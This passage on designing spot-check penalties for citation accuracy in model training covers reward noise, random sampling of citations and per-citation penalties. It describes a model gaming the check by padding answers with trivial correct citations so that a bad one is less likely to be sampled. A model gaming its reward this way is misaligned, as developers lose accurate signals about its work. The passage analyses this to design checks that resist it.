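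Very heavy penalties save less checking than the table suggests. A bus company can check few tickets and charge a large fine because passengers know about the fine in advance, but a model in training usually learns from the penalties it receives. Rare, large penalties are a noisy signal. For a perfect checker at the break-even rate, the reward for a bad citation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{gL}$, which is about 12 points for a penalty of 20 and 59 for a penalty of 500. Noise five times as large takes about 25 times as many examples to average out, which more than cancels the saving from checking one nineteenth as often. A moderate penalty with more frequent checks may therefore work as well for the same number of checks.

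How developers draw the sample also matters. If they check three citations at random from an answer with five, one of them bad, they have a 60% chance of checking the bad one. If the model adds 15 good citations for trivial statements, that chance falls to 15%. Checking a fixed share of the citations instead prevents the added ones from lowering the chance.

The penalty should also apply to each failed citation separately. If three of an answer's 20 citations are checked, the first bad citation raises the chance of a failed check from 0 to 15%, but the tenth raises it by only about 4 percentage points. If an answer received the same fixed penalty however many checks failed, a model that had already included several bad citations would have little reason to avoid another.
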